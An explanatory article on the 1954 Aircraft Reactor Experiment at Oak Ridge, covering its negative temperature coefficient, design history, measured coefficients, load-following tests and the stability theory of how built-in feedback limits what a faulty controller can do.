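# The Aircraft Reactor Experiment's Negative Temperature Coefficient, and Whether Built-In Stability Can Bound Learned Controllers

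## What is a temperature coefficient, and what was the Aircraft Reactor Experiment?

The Aircraft Reactor Experiment (ARE) was a small nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee. It ran in November 1954 and was the world's first molten-salt reactor. Its uranium fuel was part of a hot liquid salt, which a pump drove around a loop. The laboratory built it as a step towards a nuclear-powered military aircraft, which was never built. The reactor was unusually steady because its fuel became less reactive as it warmed, which checked a rise in power before any operator or instrument had to respond. Such a property limits how much harm a bad controller can do. Engineers now train some controllers, including neural networks, instead of designing them rule by rule. This raises the question of whether a machine's own physics could also limit the harm those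 controllers do.

### How fast a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split (fission) releases heat and two or three new neutrons, some of which split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k = 1, the power is steady. Reactivity is the fractional departure from that balance, (k − 1)/k, which engineers write Δk/k. The power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactivity determines how fast the power changes, not its level, so it is zero at any steady power, whether one watt or a billion.

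Even a tiny excess of k over 1 matters because neutron generations are short. In one worked example from the teaching slides *Changes in Reactor Power with time*, a generation lasts a thousandth of a second and k is 1.0005. After one second, or a thousand generations, the power has grown by a factor of 1.0005^1000, or about 1.65. After ten seconds it would have grown nearly 150-fold, and no operator could move metal rods fast enough to keep up.

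Real reactors respond far more slowly than this calculation suggests, because it leaves out delayed neutrons. Fission releases most neutrons immediately, but about 0.65 percent of those from uranium-235 come from fission fragments that decay seconds later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* (1993) defines the reactor period as the time in which power changes by a factor of e, roughly 2.7. For small reactivities, the period is about the average neutron lifetime divided by the reactivity. Without delayed neutrons, the period in the example would be 0.001/0.0005, or two seconds. Delaying 0.65 percent of the neutrons by about 13 seconds raises the average lifetime to about 0.085 seconds and the period to nearly three minutes.

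Engineers therefore measure reactivity against the delayed share. The unit is the dollar, which the European Nuclear Society's glossary defines as a reactivity equal to the delayed-neutron share. Below one dollar, the chain reaction cannot grow without delayed neutrons. Once reactivity exceeds a dollar, the neutrons released at the instant of fission are enough to make it grow, and the period can fall to a small fraction of a second.

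### Why the sign of the temperature coefficient matters

Heat changes the density of the materials in a core and the speed of the neutrons moving through them, so reactivity depends on temperature. The temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity per degree of warming.

Suppose a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, slips slightly out of the core, adding reactivity. Power rises and the fuel warms. If the coefficient is negative, the warming reduces reactivity. Once this reduction equals what the rod added, total reactivity is back at zero and power can level off, with the reactor hotter than before. If the coefficient is positive, the warming adds still more reactivity. Power climbs faster and the core warms further, and nothing in that loop stops the rise.

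*Operation of the Aircraft Reactor Experiment* (Cottrell, Hungerford and colleagues, 1955) puts the ARE's overall temperature coefficient at −6.1 × 10⁻⁵ per degree Fahrenheit. Ten degrees of warming would therefore remove about 0.0006 of reactivity, more than the 0.0005 in the example above.

A single temperature coefficient can also combine several. Fuel heats up as soon as power rises, but the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, may take many seconds to heat up. A reactor's coefficient can therefore be negative at first and positive later. Engineers can still run such a reactor, but an operator or control system must keep correctly counteracting changes in power for as long as it operates.

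### Plants, controllers and two kinds of safety

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, and the controller is whatever turns measurements into commands to the plant. A controller can be a person at a console, a circuit or a program. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit design; the ARE did not have one. Control authority is the largest effect that a controller's actuators (its motors, valves or rods) can have on the plant, whatever commands they receive. Two controllers that work through the same actuators therefore have the same authority, even if one is much better than the other.

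Safety can be inherent or engineered. Inherent safety comes from the physics or structure of the plant, so no part has to detect a fault and act. For example, water in an open pan won't get hotter than about 100 °C however high the burner is set, because the extra heat goes into making steam. This limit holds until the pan boils dry. Engineered safety relies on an added part that must detect a fault and respond, such as the cut-off switch in an electric kettle, which senses steam and breaks the circuit but can stick.

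### How the fuel became liquid

Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up its aircraft project in 1949 at the request of the Atomic Energy Commission. By 1952 the goal was supersonic flight. The laboratory's *Reactor Program of the Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Project* (1952) includes a sketch of a 350,000-pound aircraft flying at one and a half times the speed of sound, with 120 feet between reactor and crew. Shielding gets heavier as a reactor gets wider, so the designers needed a small, very hot core that produced a lot of power.

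Their first design used solid fuel. *The Aircraft Reactor Experiment* (Bettis, Schroeder and colleagues, 1957) describes pins of uranium oxide in stainless steel, with liquid sodium as the coolant and beryllium oxide blocks as the moderator. The laboratory had already bought the blocks when the designers scaled the concept up to high power on paper and found a positive temperature coefficient.

The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs slow neutrons very strongly and faster ones much less. In such a core, the temperature of the moderator sets the speed of the neutrons. A hotter moderator makes them faster, so xenon absorbs fewer of them and more are left to split uranium. *The Aircraft Reactor Experiment positive temperature coefficient of reactivity* (Touran, 2025) plots neutron energies against xenon's absorption curve and shows that the fastest neutrons lie above the range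 where xenon absorbs strongly. The effect is stronger at high power because more xenon is produced.

Touran, a nuclear engineer, writes that the solid-fuel reactor would have needed a "fast-acting, super-reliable" automatic control system. The older documents support "super-reliable" better than "fast-acting". Bettis and colleagues wrote only of the "exacting requirement" that the instability placed on any automatic control. The decision appears in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Project Quarterly Progress Report* for the period ending December 10, 1950. A joint control board had found that temperature changes in the fuel alone gave a negative coefficient, and that the positive one appeared over ten seconds or longer, as the moderator warmed. That would give a motor-driven rod plenty of time to respond. The laboratory's physicists even accepted that a positive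 coefficient might be acceptable if the moderator responded slowly enough for "slow-acting servo controls" to handle it.

The board also objected to the hardware, because it expected the solid-fuel reactor to need ten or more control rods and a somewhat complex system to move them. No one had shown that solid fuel was unworkable, and later calculations in the same quarterly report indicated that a smaller fraction of moderator would greatly reduce the positive coefficient. The laboratory suspended the solid-fuel design "temporarily" and never went back to it for the ARE. The designers could probably have managed the control problem with more rods, a different core and a dependable controller, but they preferred a plant that did not have the problem. The usual short history, in which xenon forced the change, is therefore a little too simple.

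Their remedy was a fuel that expands a lot when heated. In the first liquid design, molten fluoride salt containing uranium stood still in narrow tubes, while sodium flowed past the tubes to cool them. The tops of the tubes passed through a slab of boron carbide, a strong neutron absorber, and the salt reached a little above it. Any warming would push more fuel up past the slab, where it would no longer take part in the chain reaction. The laboratory expected this reactor to be "almost self-regulating" and to need one or two control rods.

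An early calculation tested the idea with a sudden reactivity increase of 0.001. It left out delayed neutrons and used provisional data for the salt. The calculated fuel temperature oscillated about eight times a second, but the oscillations died away within seconds and the fuel settled about 16 °C hotter than before.

Even on paper, this design kept an automatic controller. In the *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Project Quarterly Progress Report* issued in March 1951, the engineers calculated that the fuel would respond about a hundred times faster than the moderator, so the choice of fuel alone could steady the reactor against fast disturbances. The controller would handle slow changes, which occur as fuel burns up, absorbing fission products accumulate, or the crew wants a different power. It would be a slow-acting mechanism that raised or lowered the fuel level in a few special elements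 according to the coolant temperature.

The designers finally abandoned stagnant fuel because the salt conducted heat poorly. Even in tubes with a bore of 0.080 inches, the fuel at the centre would have been several hundred degrees Fahrenheit hotter than at the wall, and dangerously near boiling at high power. Loading was also awkward, because the salt expands on melting and might have burst a tube as the reactor warmed up. Pumping the fuel out to a heat exchanger solved both problems.

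By 1952 the laboratory gave two main reasons for choosing circulating fuel. The first was inherent stability, which it called "imperative" given the power density and dependable control that an aircraft requires. The second was that circulation moved the heat exchanger out of the core. But circulating fuel also carries some of its delayed neutrons out of the core, which weakens their steadying effect on the reactor. The laboratory had worried about this, but by then it thought that circulation had its own damping effect that might make up for the loss.

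### The reactor as built

The ARE's core was a cylinder about three feet across and three feet long, made of the beryllium oxide blocks from the abandoned design. Tubes of Inconel, a nickel alloy, ran through holes in the blocks. The fuel, a mixture of sodium, zirconium and uranium fluorides, flowed through these tubes in six parallel circuits, each crossing the core eleven times. Liquid sodium filled the gaps between the blocks and cooled them.

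The fuel flowed from the core to heat exchangers, where blowers drove helium across finned pipes. The helium carried the heat to water, which ran to a sewer. A magnetic clutch between the motor and the blower let operators vary the helium flow smoothly. The blowers therefore controlled most of the load, which is whatever removes heat from a reactor and so makes up the demand for power.

The old blocks left one serious defect, which was that the tubes could not be arranged to drain, so the fuel could not run out of the core by gravity in an emergency or for a repair. Bettis and colleagues report that the team accepted this and adopted "rather drastic safety features" to compensate.

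The control equipment was conventional. Three shim rods (the safety rods), filled with boron carbide, hung from electromagnets. If the fission rate rose too high or too fast, a circuit cut the current and the rods fell into the core. This emergency shutdown, or scram, is a clear example of engineered safety, since it works only if the detectors, circuit and magnets all work. For fine adjustments, an operator or a servo circuit that followed a neutron detector moved a single stainless steel regulating rod at the centre. The fuel's expansion worked at the same time without using any of this equipment.

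Cottrell and colleagues give the figures that fix the authority of the rods:

| Rods | Total reactivity | Fastest motor-driven change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating rod | 0.4% | 0.011% per second |
| Each shim rod | 5.8% | 0.45% per minute |
| Three shim rods together | about 17% | about 1.35% per minute |

They equate the regulating rod's 0.4 percent with one dollar. A dollar is 0.65 percent for stationary uranium-235 fuel, but it was lower here because the fuel circulated. The fuel took about 47 seconds to go round the loop and spent only eight of them in the core, so many delayed neutrons were emitted in the pipes. Fully withdrawing the regulating rod took a little over half a minute, whether a person or a machine gave the command. The shim rods together were worth more than forty dollars. In principle, a controller with access to all four rods could add enough reactivity to cause trouble,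 but only slowly.

The crew began adding uranium on October 30, 1954. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on the afternoon of November 3, and the crew shut it down for the last time on the evening of November 12. Nuclear operation lasted 221 hours, the last 74 of them in the megawatt range, and the highest sustained power was 2.5 megawatts.

Radioactive gas leaked from the fuel pump into the concrete pits around the equipment, and the team could not repair the leak because they could not drain the fuel. Instead, they rigged up compressed-air jets to draw the gas out of the pits and sent it through a temporary pipe to a point about 1,000 feet from the building. The reactor's negative temperature coefficient offered no protection against a leaking seal. The reactor kept running despite the leak and produced about 96 megawatt-hours in total, against a target of roughly 100. Most of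 that energy left the building as heat in water.

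## How did the demand for power set the reactor's output?

The ARE's crew set the reactor's power mainly with the helium blower. A faster blower took more heat out of the fuel, and the chain reaction sped up until it replaced that heat. Moving the control rods changed the power for a few minutes but had a lasting effect only on the fuel's temperature.

### One trip round the loop

Cottrell and colleagues explain this by following a "slug" of fuel, a short stretch of the liquid in the pipes. Suppose the fuel is at the same temperature all the way round the loop, and an operator switches on the blower. A slug just entering the heat exchanger loses heat to the helium and reaches the core about 20 seconds later. It is now cooler and therefore denser than the fuel it replaces, so it brings more uranium atoms into the same space, which raises the reactivity and the power.

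The extra fission heats the slug as it crosses the core. The slug expands, which leaves less uranium in the core and lowers reactivity again. After eight seconds the slug leaves the core, and 47 seconds after the start it is back at the heat exchanger. The fuel behind it goes through the same cycle. Power levels off once the fuel gains as much heat in the core as it loses outside.

The fuel did hold together in slugs. *The Aircraft Reactor Experiment-Physics* (Ergen, Callihan and colleagues, 1957) reports that when the crew added uranium in batches, the neutron counts jumped each time an enriched stretch of salt passed through the core. After one shutdown, the counters showed a pulse every 47 seconds as the most radioactive stretch came round again, and the pulses stayed visible for about 12 minutes.

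In a steady state, both temperature and power are constant. The temperature is constant only if the core makes heat as fast as the load removes it, so the power P must equal the load L. The power is constant only if reactivity is zero. Let r be the reactivity that the crew adds by moving the rods, a the size of the negative temperature coefficient, T the mean temperature, and T₀ its value before the rods moved. Then r − a(T − T₀) = 0, which gives T = T₀ + r/a. To a good approximation, then, the load sets only the power and the rods set only the temperature.

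Demand no longer sets the reactor's output at very low power, because fission then makes too little heat to change the fuel's temperature. When no heat was being removed, the rods set the ARE's power, usually with a servo circuit adjusting them. Bettis and Ergen, in *Aircraft Reactor Experiment*, write that the temperature coefficient controlled the system reliably from 200 kilowatts upward. A sudden increase in cooling also had a more violent effect at low power. The shortest reactor period the crew saw in high-power operation was ten seconds. Cottrell and colleagues extrapolated their readings down to one kilowatt and concluded that the blower could have produced periods of a second or less.

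The crew first tried to draw power on the afternoon of November 9. They started the blower with the reactor at about 200 kilowatts, and the power began to rise. But they had set the safety circuit too low, and it dropped the rods at about 260 kilowatts. After a second false start they raised the limit to about 4 megawatts, switched off the servo and ran the blower at only 170 revolutions per minute. The power climbed for 17 minutes and levelled off at about 500 kilowatts.

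### Measuring the coefficients

The team's operating plan of July 1954 required them to end the experiment and drain the fuel if the reactor's temperature coefficient turned out to be positive. They also had an automatic temperature controller ready in case the coefficient was negative but too weak to steady the reactor, though they never used it. On November 2, the day before the reactor first sustained a chain reaction, they cooled the fuel for five minutes and watched the neutron counters. The counts rose as the fuel cooled, indicating that the coefficient was negative.

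Getting the size right was harder. Cottrell and colleagues settled on these values:

| Part of the reactor | Reactivity change per °F | How the crew measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel alone | −9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | First six minutes of a slow warm-up |
| Whole reactor | About −6 × 10⁻⁵ | Rest of the same warm-up |
| Sodium | −5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | Sudden cooling of the sodium |
| Moderator | +6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | Slow cooling of the sodium, minus the sodium's own effect |

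The first two come from experiment H-5, on the night of November 9. The crew left the heat removal alone and let the reactor warm by about 50°F over 45 minutes. The servo held the fission power constant by withdrawing the regulating rod, so the rod's movement measured the reactivity lost to warming. Each inch of rod was worth about 0.00033 of reactivity. For the first six minutes the rod moved 0.296 inches per degree, which gives the fuel's coefficient. After that it moved only 0.183 inches per degree, because the rest of the core was now warming too. In a later run, H-9, the crew slowly cooled the whole reactor through the sodium and measured its overall coefficient as −6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

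The crew had tried a quicker method just before H-5. They cooled the fuel suddenly and compared the rod's movement with the falling temperature. Within one five-minute run, the apparent coefficient went from −16 × 10⁻⁵ to −4.4 × 10⁻⁵. This was partly because the core's layout sent cooled fuel first to the central tubes, where it had the most effect on reactivity, so reactivity jumped before the average temperature had changed much. The thermometers were also slow to respond.

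To measure the sodium's effect on reactivity (H-7), the crew ran the sodium blowers at full speed with the reactor at about 33 kilowatts. The sodium cooled by about 3.5°F in a minute and a half, too quickly for the moderator's temperature to follow, and reactivity rose by 0.00035. Cottrell and colleagues subtracted the part due to the fuel cooling slightly and attributed the rest to the sodium.

To measure the moderator's effect (H-10), the crew cooled the sodium slowly enough for the beryllium oxide blocks to cool with it, while keeping the fuel's temperature roughly constant. Over 50 minutes the sodium's average temperature fell by 27°F. The servo withdrew the rod a net 0.9 inches, so cooling these parts had lowered reactivity. Together, the sodium and moderator had a coefficient of +1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Since the sodium's own coefficient was negative, the moderator's had to be strongly positive.

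The sodium and moderator values are rough, because the sodium value rests on temperature changes of a few degrees and any error in it carries over to the moderator value. The fuel, sodium and moderator values sum to −8.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the measured value for the whole reactor warming together was −6 × 10⁻⁵. The moderator value's positive sign does not depend on these figures, however. Warming the fuel alone removed more reactivity than warming the whole reactor, so something that warmed slowly must have been adding reactivity. Ergen and colleagues identify it as the moderator.

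The ARE was stable even though its moderator had a positive temperature coefficient. When power rose, fission heated the fuel immediately, and the fuel's strong negative coefficient reduced reactivity within seconds. The moderator took minutes to warm, and even then it cancelled only about two-fifths of the fuel's effect. If the moderator's coefficient had outweighed those of the fuel and sodium together, the ARE would have had the same slow instability as the solid-fuel design.

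The loss of uranium from the core as the salt expands also does not fully account for the fuel's coefficient. From the measured density of the salt, Cottrell and colleagues calculated that this loss should give about −3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per degree, but the measured value was more than two and a half times as large. Ergen and colleagues still regard expansion as the main cause but accept that effects other than the loss of uranium contributed. One possible contributor, which they describe themselves, is that the expanding salt also carries neutron-scattering material out of the core.

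### Changing the load

The clearest record of the reactor following its load comes from the early afternoon of November 10. At 12:59, with the reactor running at about 50 kilowatts, the crew started the fuel blower and brought it to 500 revolutions per minute. Power overshot to just over 1 megawatt, then oscillated before settling at around 900 kilowatts about four minutes later. The fuel entering the core cooled from 1,335°F to 1,256°F, while the fuel leaving it warmed from 1,405°F to 1,475°F. The mean temperature fell by only 5°F, although the power rose eighteenfold.

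Doubling the blower speed at 13:10 raised the power from about 1 megawatt to 1.8. Later the crew switched the blower off for two minutes and restarted it at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The power peaked at 2.6 megawatts and settled at 2.2.

Cottrell and colleagues fitted a formula to runs like these. The heat drawn from the fuel, in megawatts, was 0.506 × √(0.75s), where s is the blower speed in hundreds of revolutions per minute. At 1,590 revolutions per minute this gives 1.75 megawatts, which matches what they observed. The formula has no term for rod position. Doubling the power took about four times the blower speed, because power varied with the square root of that speed.

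In experiment H-6, in the first hour of November 10, the crew went further and used the load to restart the chain reaction. They turned off the fuel blower and pushed the regulating rod in by 12 inches, which made the reactor subcritical, so its chain reaction began to die away. The sodium blowers were still removing about 400 kilowatts. As the reactor cooled, its reactivity rose. Within five minutes, without anyone moving a rod again, it was critical and steady at 400 kilowatts.

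The temperatures in H-6 fit the simple theory well. Inserting the rod removed 0.4 percent of reactivity. With a coefficient of −6.1 × 10⁻⁵ per degree, the reactor would have to cool by 66°F to make up for this, and the fuel's mean temperature fell by 65°F. The close agreement is partly luck, because five minutes was too short for the whole core to reach an even temperature. The reactor was also only slightly subcritical. Cooling could not have made up for inserting all the shim rods, which were worth about 17 percent.

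The crew then turned the fuel blower to full speed. Power jumped briefly to 3 megawatts, an interlock slowed the blower because the fuel was getting too cold, and the reactor levelled off at 1 megawatt. Two days later they showed visitors similar load changes, taking the reactor between roughly 100 kilowatts and 2 megawatts 24 times in 12 hours.

At high power, the fuel's temperature rise across the core was about 40 percent greater than the nearby thermocouples showed. Their readings also appeared to lag behind the nuclear instruments by one to two minutes. The team never fully explained either fault, but they later corrected the temperatures using thermocouples farther along the pipes. For the longest run, the heat output calculated from the corrected temperatures agreed to within 7 percent with the heat carried away by the cooling water. A controller that relied on the original readings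 would have acted late and on the wrong temperatures. The reactor's own feedback needed no instruments, because the fuel's density depended on its actual temperature.

### Why the power swung

The two main accounts seem to disagree on whether the ARE oscillated. Ergen and colleagues write that its operation "did not show any tendency toward oscillations", but Cottrell and colleagues list oscillation among the reactor's typical responses. They report that after a change in load, power overshot and then swung about its new level for roughly two cycles of about two minutes each.

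Before the experiment, the fear was that power swings would no longer die away because so many delayed neutrons would be lost to the pipes. The reactor did lose delayed neutrons this way. When the crew gradually stopped the fuel pump at a power of about one watt, those neutrons stayed in the core, and the servo had to insert the regulating rod its full 12 inches to compensate. Even so, the ARE's power swings faded within minutes, as the laboratory had come to expect. When the crew left the load and the rods alone, the power did not show even the small ripple that the team had expected from machinery vibration.

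The swings after a change in load probably came from the length of the loop. Fuel took about 20 seconds to travel from the heat exchanger to the core, and about as long to return. Each end of the loop therefore responded to conditions at the other end about 20 seconds earlier, and the power could overshoot in that time. Long delays can make a feedback system unstable, so the negative coefficient alone did not guarantee that the swings would fade. They did fade in the experiment, at the one fuel flow rate that the crew used at high power.

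### Pulling out a rod at full power

Experiment H-8 tested the opposite case, in which the load stayed the same and the rod moved. At 11:10 on November 10, with the reactor at about 2.2 megawatts, the crew withdrew the regulating rod its full 12 inches over 37 seconds, which added one dollar of reactivity.

The power peaked at 3.9 megawatts after 35 seconds. Over about the same time, the fuel's mean temperature rose from 1,395°F to 1,440°F. The power then drifted down to 2.9 megawatts over about three minutes, when the crew pushed the rod back in. The power fell to 1.4 megawatts before drifting back up to 2.2, and the temperature returned almost to its starting value.

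The fuel's coefficient kept the peak modest. The rod added about 0.00011 of reactivity each second, and the fuel had to warm by 1.1°F per second to cancel it. The recorded average was 0.9°F per second, so warming removed most of the dollar of reactivity while the rod was still moving. Dividing a dollar by the fuel's coefficient gives a rise of 41°F, close to the 45°F the crew saw. If they had left the rod out, the moderator would have kept warming and adding reactivity, and the whole-reactor coefficient implies a final rise of about 66°F.

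Hotter fuel gives up more heat to the same flow of helium, so the load rose by about 8 percent, to 2.4 megawatts. At the end of the three minutes the core was making 2.9 megawatts, and Cottrell and colleagues attribute the extra half megawatt to continued heating of the reactor itself. The rod thus had a small lasting effect on output by changing the temperature.

The dollar of reactivity was also added gradually. The operating plan had called for sudden steps, starting at a tenth of a dollar and working up to a full one. The rod had a second drive that was ten times as fast, but the crew never used it. H-8 therefore shows that the fuel could compensate for a rod withdrawn over 37 seconds, but not what would have happened if a full dollar had been added almost at once.

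### Twenty-five hours at constant power

At 18:25 on November 10 the crew began their longest high-power run, H-11, at 2.12 megawatts. According to the log, the servo held the power for the first 70 minutes. The crew then switched it off, and for the remaining 24 hours the temperature coefficient kept the reactor steady without automatic control of the rods. The fuel's mean temperature stayed between 1,309°F and 1,312°F. An operator corrected drifts of a degree or two by withdrawing the regulating rod by hand a few times, 0.3 inches in all.

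The run was meant to look for xenon-135, the neutron absorber that had caused the trouble in the solid-fuel design. The team calculated that if all the xenon stayed in the fuel, it would remove 0.2 percent of reactivity in 25 hours. Because the reactor regulated itself, that loss would have lowered its mean temperature by about 33°F if the rods had not been moved. The operator withdrew only 0.3 inches of rod, which added 0.01 percent of reactivity, a twentieth of the predicted loss.

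Even that is an upper limit. The reactor ended the run a degree hotter than it began, so the operator had probably withdrawn the rod too far, and other small disturbances could have caused the drift. The crew then ran the reactor at a tenth of full power for ten hours. If much xenon had been forming in the fuel, it should have built up during this time, but they saw no sign of it. Cottrell and colleagues think the gas escaped as the fuel swirled through the pump. Because the fuel held almost no xenon, xenon cannot explain the moderator's positive coefficient in the ARE.

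Ergen and colleagues write that the reactor's unexpected stability made this measurement possible. A drift of a few percent in the power level would have hidden an effect this small.

### Could it have run without rods?

Ergen and colleagues state in their 1957 paper that the control rods did not determine the power output and "only influenced the average temperature". H-6 and H-8 support this for steady operation at high power, except that heat removal changes slightly with temperature. It is not true for the first few minutes after a rod moves, when the power in H-8 rose by about three-quarters, or at low power, where the rods and the servo set the output.

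They also say that a reactor of this kind could quite possibly run without control rods, partly because a molten-salt reactor has other ways to do several of the jobs that rods do in a conventional reactor. Rods make up for uranium as it burns away, but an operator can add uranium to a liquid fuel while the reactor runs. Rods also hold extra reactivity in reserve so that the reactor can restart after a shutdown despite the build-up of xenon, but the ARE's fuel kept hardly any xenon. Operators would set the temperature by adjusting the uranium concentration, and the load would set the power.

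The ARE never ran without its control rods, which the crew used to start the reactor, hold it at low power, choose its temperature and stop it. When the crew removed the load by switching off the fuel blower during a demonstration on November 12, the power fell from 1.8 megawatts to about 130 kilowatts in eight minutes, but the chain reaction continued, replacing the heat that still escaped. To end the chain reaction without rods, an operator would have had to heat the fuel further, dilute it or drain it, and the fuel tubes in the ARE's core could not drain.

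## What can a bad controller still do to a reactor with built-in feedback?

The ARE's negative temperature coefficient limits the lasting effect any controller can have by moving the control rods. If the controller moves the rods to add reactivity u, the fuel settles at a temperature higher by u/|α|, where |α| is the size of the coefficient, and the power returns to roughly the load. A careful operator and a program written to wreck the reactor would bring it to the same steady temperature if they left the rods in the same position.

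For the regulating rod's full 0.4 percent of reactivity, u/|α| is about 66°F. The fuel in H-8 would eventually have warmed by that much if the crew had left the rod out. It was still getting hotter after 49 seconds, but the crew pushed the rod back in before it had warmed by the full 66°F.

This limit depends on the coefficient being negative. Theler and Bonetto (2010), in *On the stability of the point reactor kinetics equations*, call the basic neutron problem "unstable by nature". In a reactor with no temperature feedback, any lasting positive reactivity, however small, makes the power grow without bound.

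The temperature limit also depends on the limit on u. A controller that could add 2 percent of reactivity to the ARE could have raised its temperature by about 330°F. In the 25-hour run the fuel left the core at 1,522°F, so that rise would have taken the fuel past 1,850°F. The three shim rods were worth 17 percent in all, but withdrawing a rod adds reactivity only from the part still in the core. The rods had to offset the reactivity from any extra uranium, so the crew set the largest possible u when they chose how much uranium to load. A molten-salt reactor can keep this reserve small because operators can add uranium while it runs.

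The rods' small lasting effect on power has a limit too. In H-8, the load rose by about 4.4 kilowatts for each °F the fuel warmed. If the crew had left the rod out until the fuel was 66°F hotter, the steady output would have risen from 2.2 megawatts to about 2.5.

### Why the power can swing

The limit u/|α| applies only after the reactor has settled. To see what can happen before that, take the simplest model that includes the feedback. It treats the core as having a single temperature and leaves out delayed neutrons. Let P be the fission power, Q the load at the starting temperature, and θ the rise above that temperature. Let x be ln(P/Q), which is zero when power equals load. Λ is the neutron generation time, C is the heat needed to warm the core by one degree, and h is the extra cooling for each degree of warming. Then:

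dx/dt = (u − |α|θ)/Λ

C dθ/dt = P − Q − hθ

In the first equation, the fractional growth rate of power equals the net reactivity divided by the generation time. In the second, any heat the load does not remove warms the core.

Suppose the rods are still, h is zero, and something has pushed the power above the load. The fuel warms and its reactivity falls below zero, so the power starts to drop. When the power is back to the level of the load, the fuel is still hotter than at the start, so the power keeps falling. The fuel then cools past its starting temperature before the power recovers to match the load. The cycle repeats at the same size forever, like a weight bouncing on a spring without friction.

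*Theoretical Dynamics Analysis of the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment*, by Kerlin, Ball and Steffy (1971), gives figures for a later Oak Ridge reactor, the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE). With its original uranium-235 fuel, the MSRE had a generation time of 0.00024 seconds, a fuel coefficient of −4.84 × 10⁻⁵ per °F and a heat capacity of 4.19 megawatt-seconds per °F for the fuel in the core. In the simple model, the reactor oscillates about once every ten seconds at its full power of 8 megawatts. The real reactor behaved differently because it had delayed neutrons, and Kerlin and colleagues found its behaviour satisfactory in much fuller calculations.

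The swings stay the same size because the model conserves a quantity that works like the energy of the bouncing weight:

H = |α|θ²/(2Λ) + (Q/C)(eˣ − 1 − x)

The first term grows as the temperature moves away from its starting value, and the second as the power moves away from the load. Neither can be negative, and H is zero only when the reactor is at rest. H is not the heat in the core, and its units are not those of energy. Differentiating it and substituting the two equations gives:

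dH/dt = [u(P − Q) − |α|hθ²]/(ΛC)

The term with h can only reduce H. If the rods are still and hotter fuel loses more heat, the swings die away. If a controller moves the rods once and leaves them there, the swings die away around the new resting temperature. The only term that can increase H is u(P − Q), the rods' reactivity multiplied by the excess of power over load. The reactor is therefore passive in the control engineer's sense, meaning that it never gives out more of H than it has stored or received. This is unrelated to passive safety in reactors.

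A controller can still increase H a great deal by keeping u(P − Q) positive. To do this, it holds the rods out while power is above the load and in while power is below it, much like pushing a swing in time with its motion.

In the model without damping, the temperature swings about a midpoint that is u/|α| above normal with the rods out and u/|α| below normal with the rods in by the same amount. If the controller switches the rods each time the temperature reaches an extreme, each new extreme is 2u/|α| further from normal than the last. Suppose the rods are worth 0.2 percent in either direction, which is half the ARE's regulating rod each way, and the coefficient is the fuel's own. Holding the rods in either position would shift the steady temperature by only 20°F, but switching them at each extreme would add 41°F with every half-swing. After ten half-swings, the temperature would be more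 than 400°F from normal. A negative coefficient and weak rods therefore limit the steady temperature, but damping is needed to limit the swings.

The ARE's crew never tried to make the reactor's swings grow by moving the regulating rod in time with them. The rod took 37 seconds to cross its range, so it could not have kept up with a swing lasting a few seconds. It could have kept time with the two-minute swings that followed a change in load, but those faded so quickly that a controller would have had to overcome strong damping.

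Tests with small rod movements can also understate how strongly a reactor responds to large ones. *The Describing Function of Nuclear Reactors* (1959) calculates how a water-moderated reactor responds when its reactivity rises and falls in a regular wave. Near the reactor's natural frequency, doubling the size of the wave more than doubles the response, so scaling up the results of a small test would give too low an estimate.

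### Where the damping comes from

Oak Ridge's engineers knew before they built the ARE that the negative coefficient alone would not determine whether the reactor oscillated. The laboratory's 1952 memorandum *Note on the Non-Linear Kinetics of Circulating-Fuel Reactors* proves that swings cannot grow by themselves in an idealised reactor with no delayed neutrons and with fuel that enters the core at a constant temperature. Swings in such a reactor die away unless they repeat in exactly the time the fuel takes to cross the core, or in that time divided by a whole number.

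Circulating fuel normally damps power swings. When power has been high for a while, the fuel leaving the core is hotter and carries away more heat, which opposes the swing. The exception is a swing whose period exactly equals the time fuel takes to cross the core. Each slug of fuel then passes through one complete power cycle and picks up the same total heat, so the fuel leaves at a constant temperature and the circulation no longer opposes the swing.

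The ARE's physicists drew confidence from work of this kind. Ergen, Callihan and colleagues cite Ergen's 1954 proof that circulation tends to damp oscillations.

Delayed neutrons can also work against stability. *The Kinetics of Circulating Fuel Reactors* (1958) considers the fission fragments that leave the core, travel round the loop and release their neutrons after they return. The paper finds that this can produce resonances and discusses whether they could make the power swing indefinitely. The 1952 proof does not rule this out, because it ignores delayed neutrons. The effect of the returning fragments was noticeable in the ARE, where Cottrell and colleagues report that the first pulse after one low-power scram doubled the neutron level. At high power, though, nobody saw self-sustaining swings.

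Lyapunov's second method is a general way to prove a system stable without solving its equations. It requires a quantity like H, which is zero at rest, positive everywhere else and never increases. If one exists, the system cannot run away from its resting state. Ergen, Lipkin and Nohel (1957) applied the method to reactors in *Applications of Liapounov's Second Method in Reactor Dynamics*. *A Study of Nonlinear Reactor Dynamics* (1960) derived stability conditions partly through an analogy with electrical circuits, which is related to the later passivity argument. The paper included delayed neutrons and allowed the feedback to be nonlinear.

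Smets (1961), in *On the Stability of Homogeneous Nuclear Reactors with Non-Linear Reactivity Dependence on Temperature*, let the coefficient vary with temperature and fully solved the case in which it varies linearly. Power and temperature then stay bounded and settle to constant values, provided that reactivity falls when the temperature becomes very high, so the coefficient doesn't have to be negative at every temperature. But Smets also found that some of these reactors have two stable steady states, so a controller's earlier actions can affect which one the reactor settles into.

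These results are for reactors with one temperature, but the ARE's fuel and moderator had different temperatures, and their temperature coefficients had opposite signs. Shotkin (1964), in *A Nonlinear Analysis of a Reactor with Two Temperature Coefficients*, found that a model with two temperatures can settle into a permanent oscillation. For some parameter values and starting conditions, the model's feedback fails to stop its solutions from becoming infinite in a finite time, which can't happen in a real reactor. The MSRE was better placed than the ARE in this respect because its fuel and graphite moderator both had negative coefficients, according to Kerlin and colleagues.

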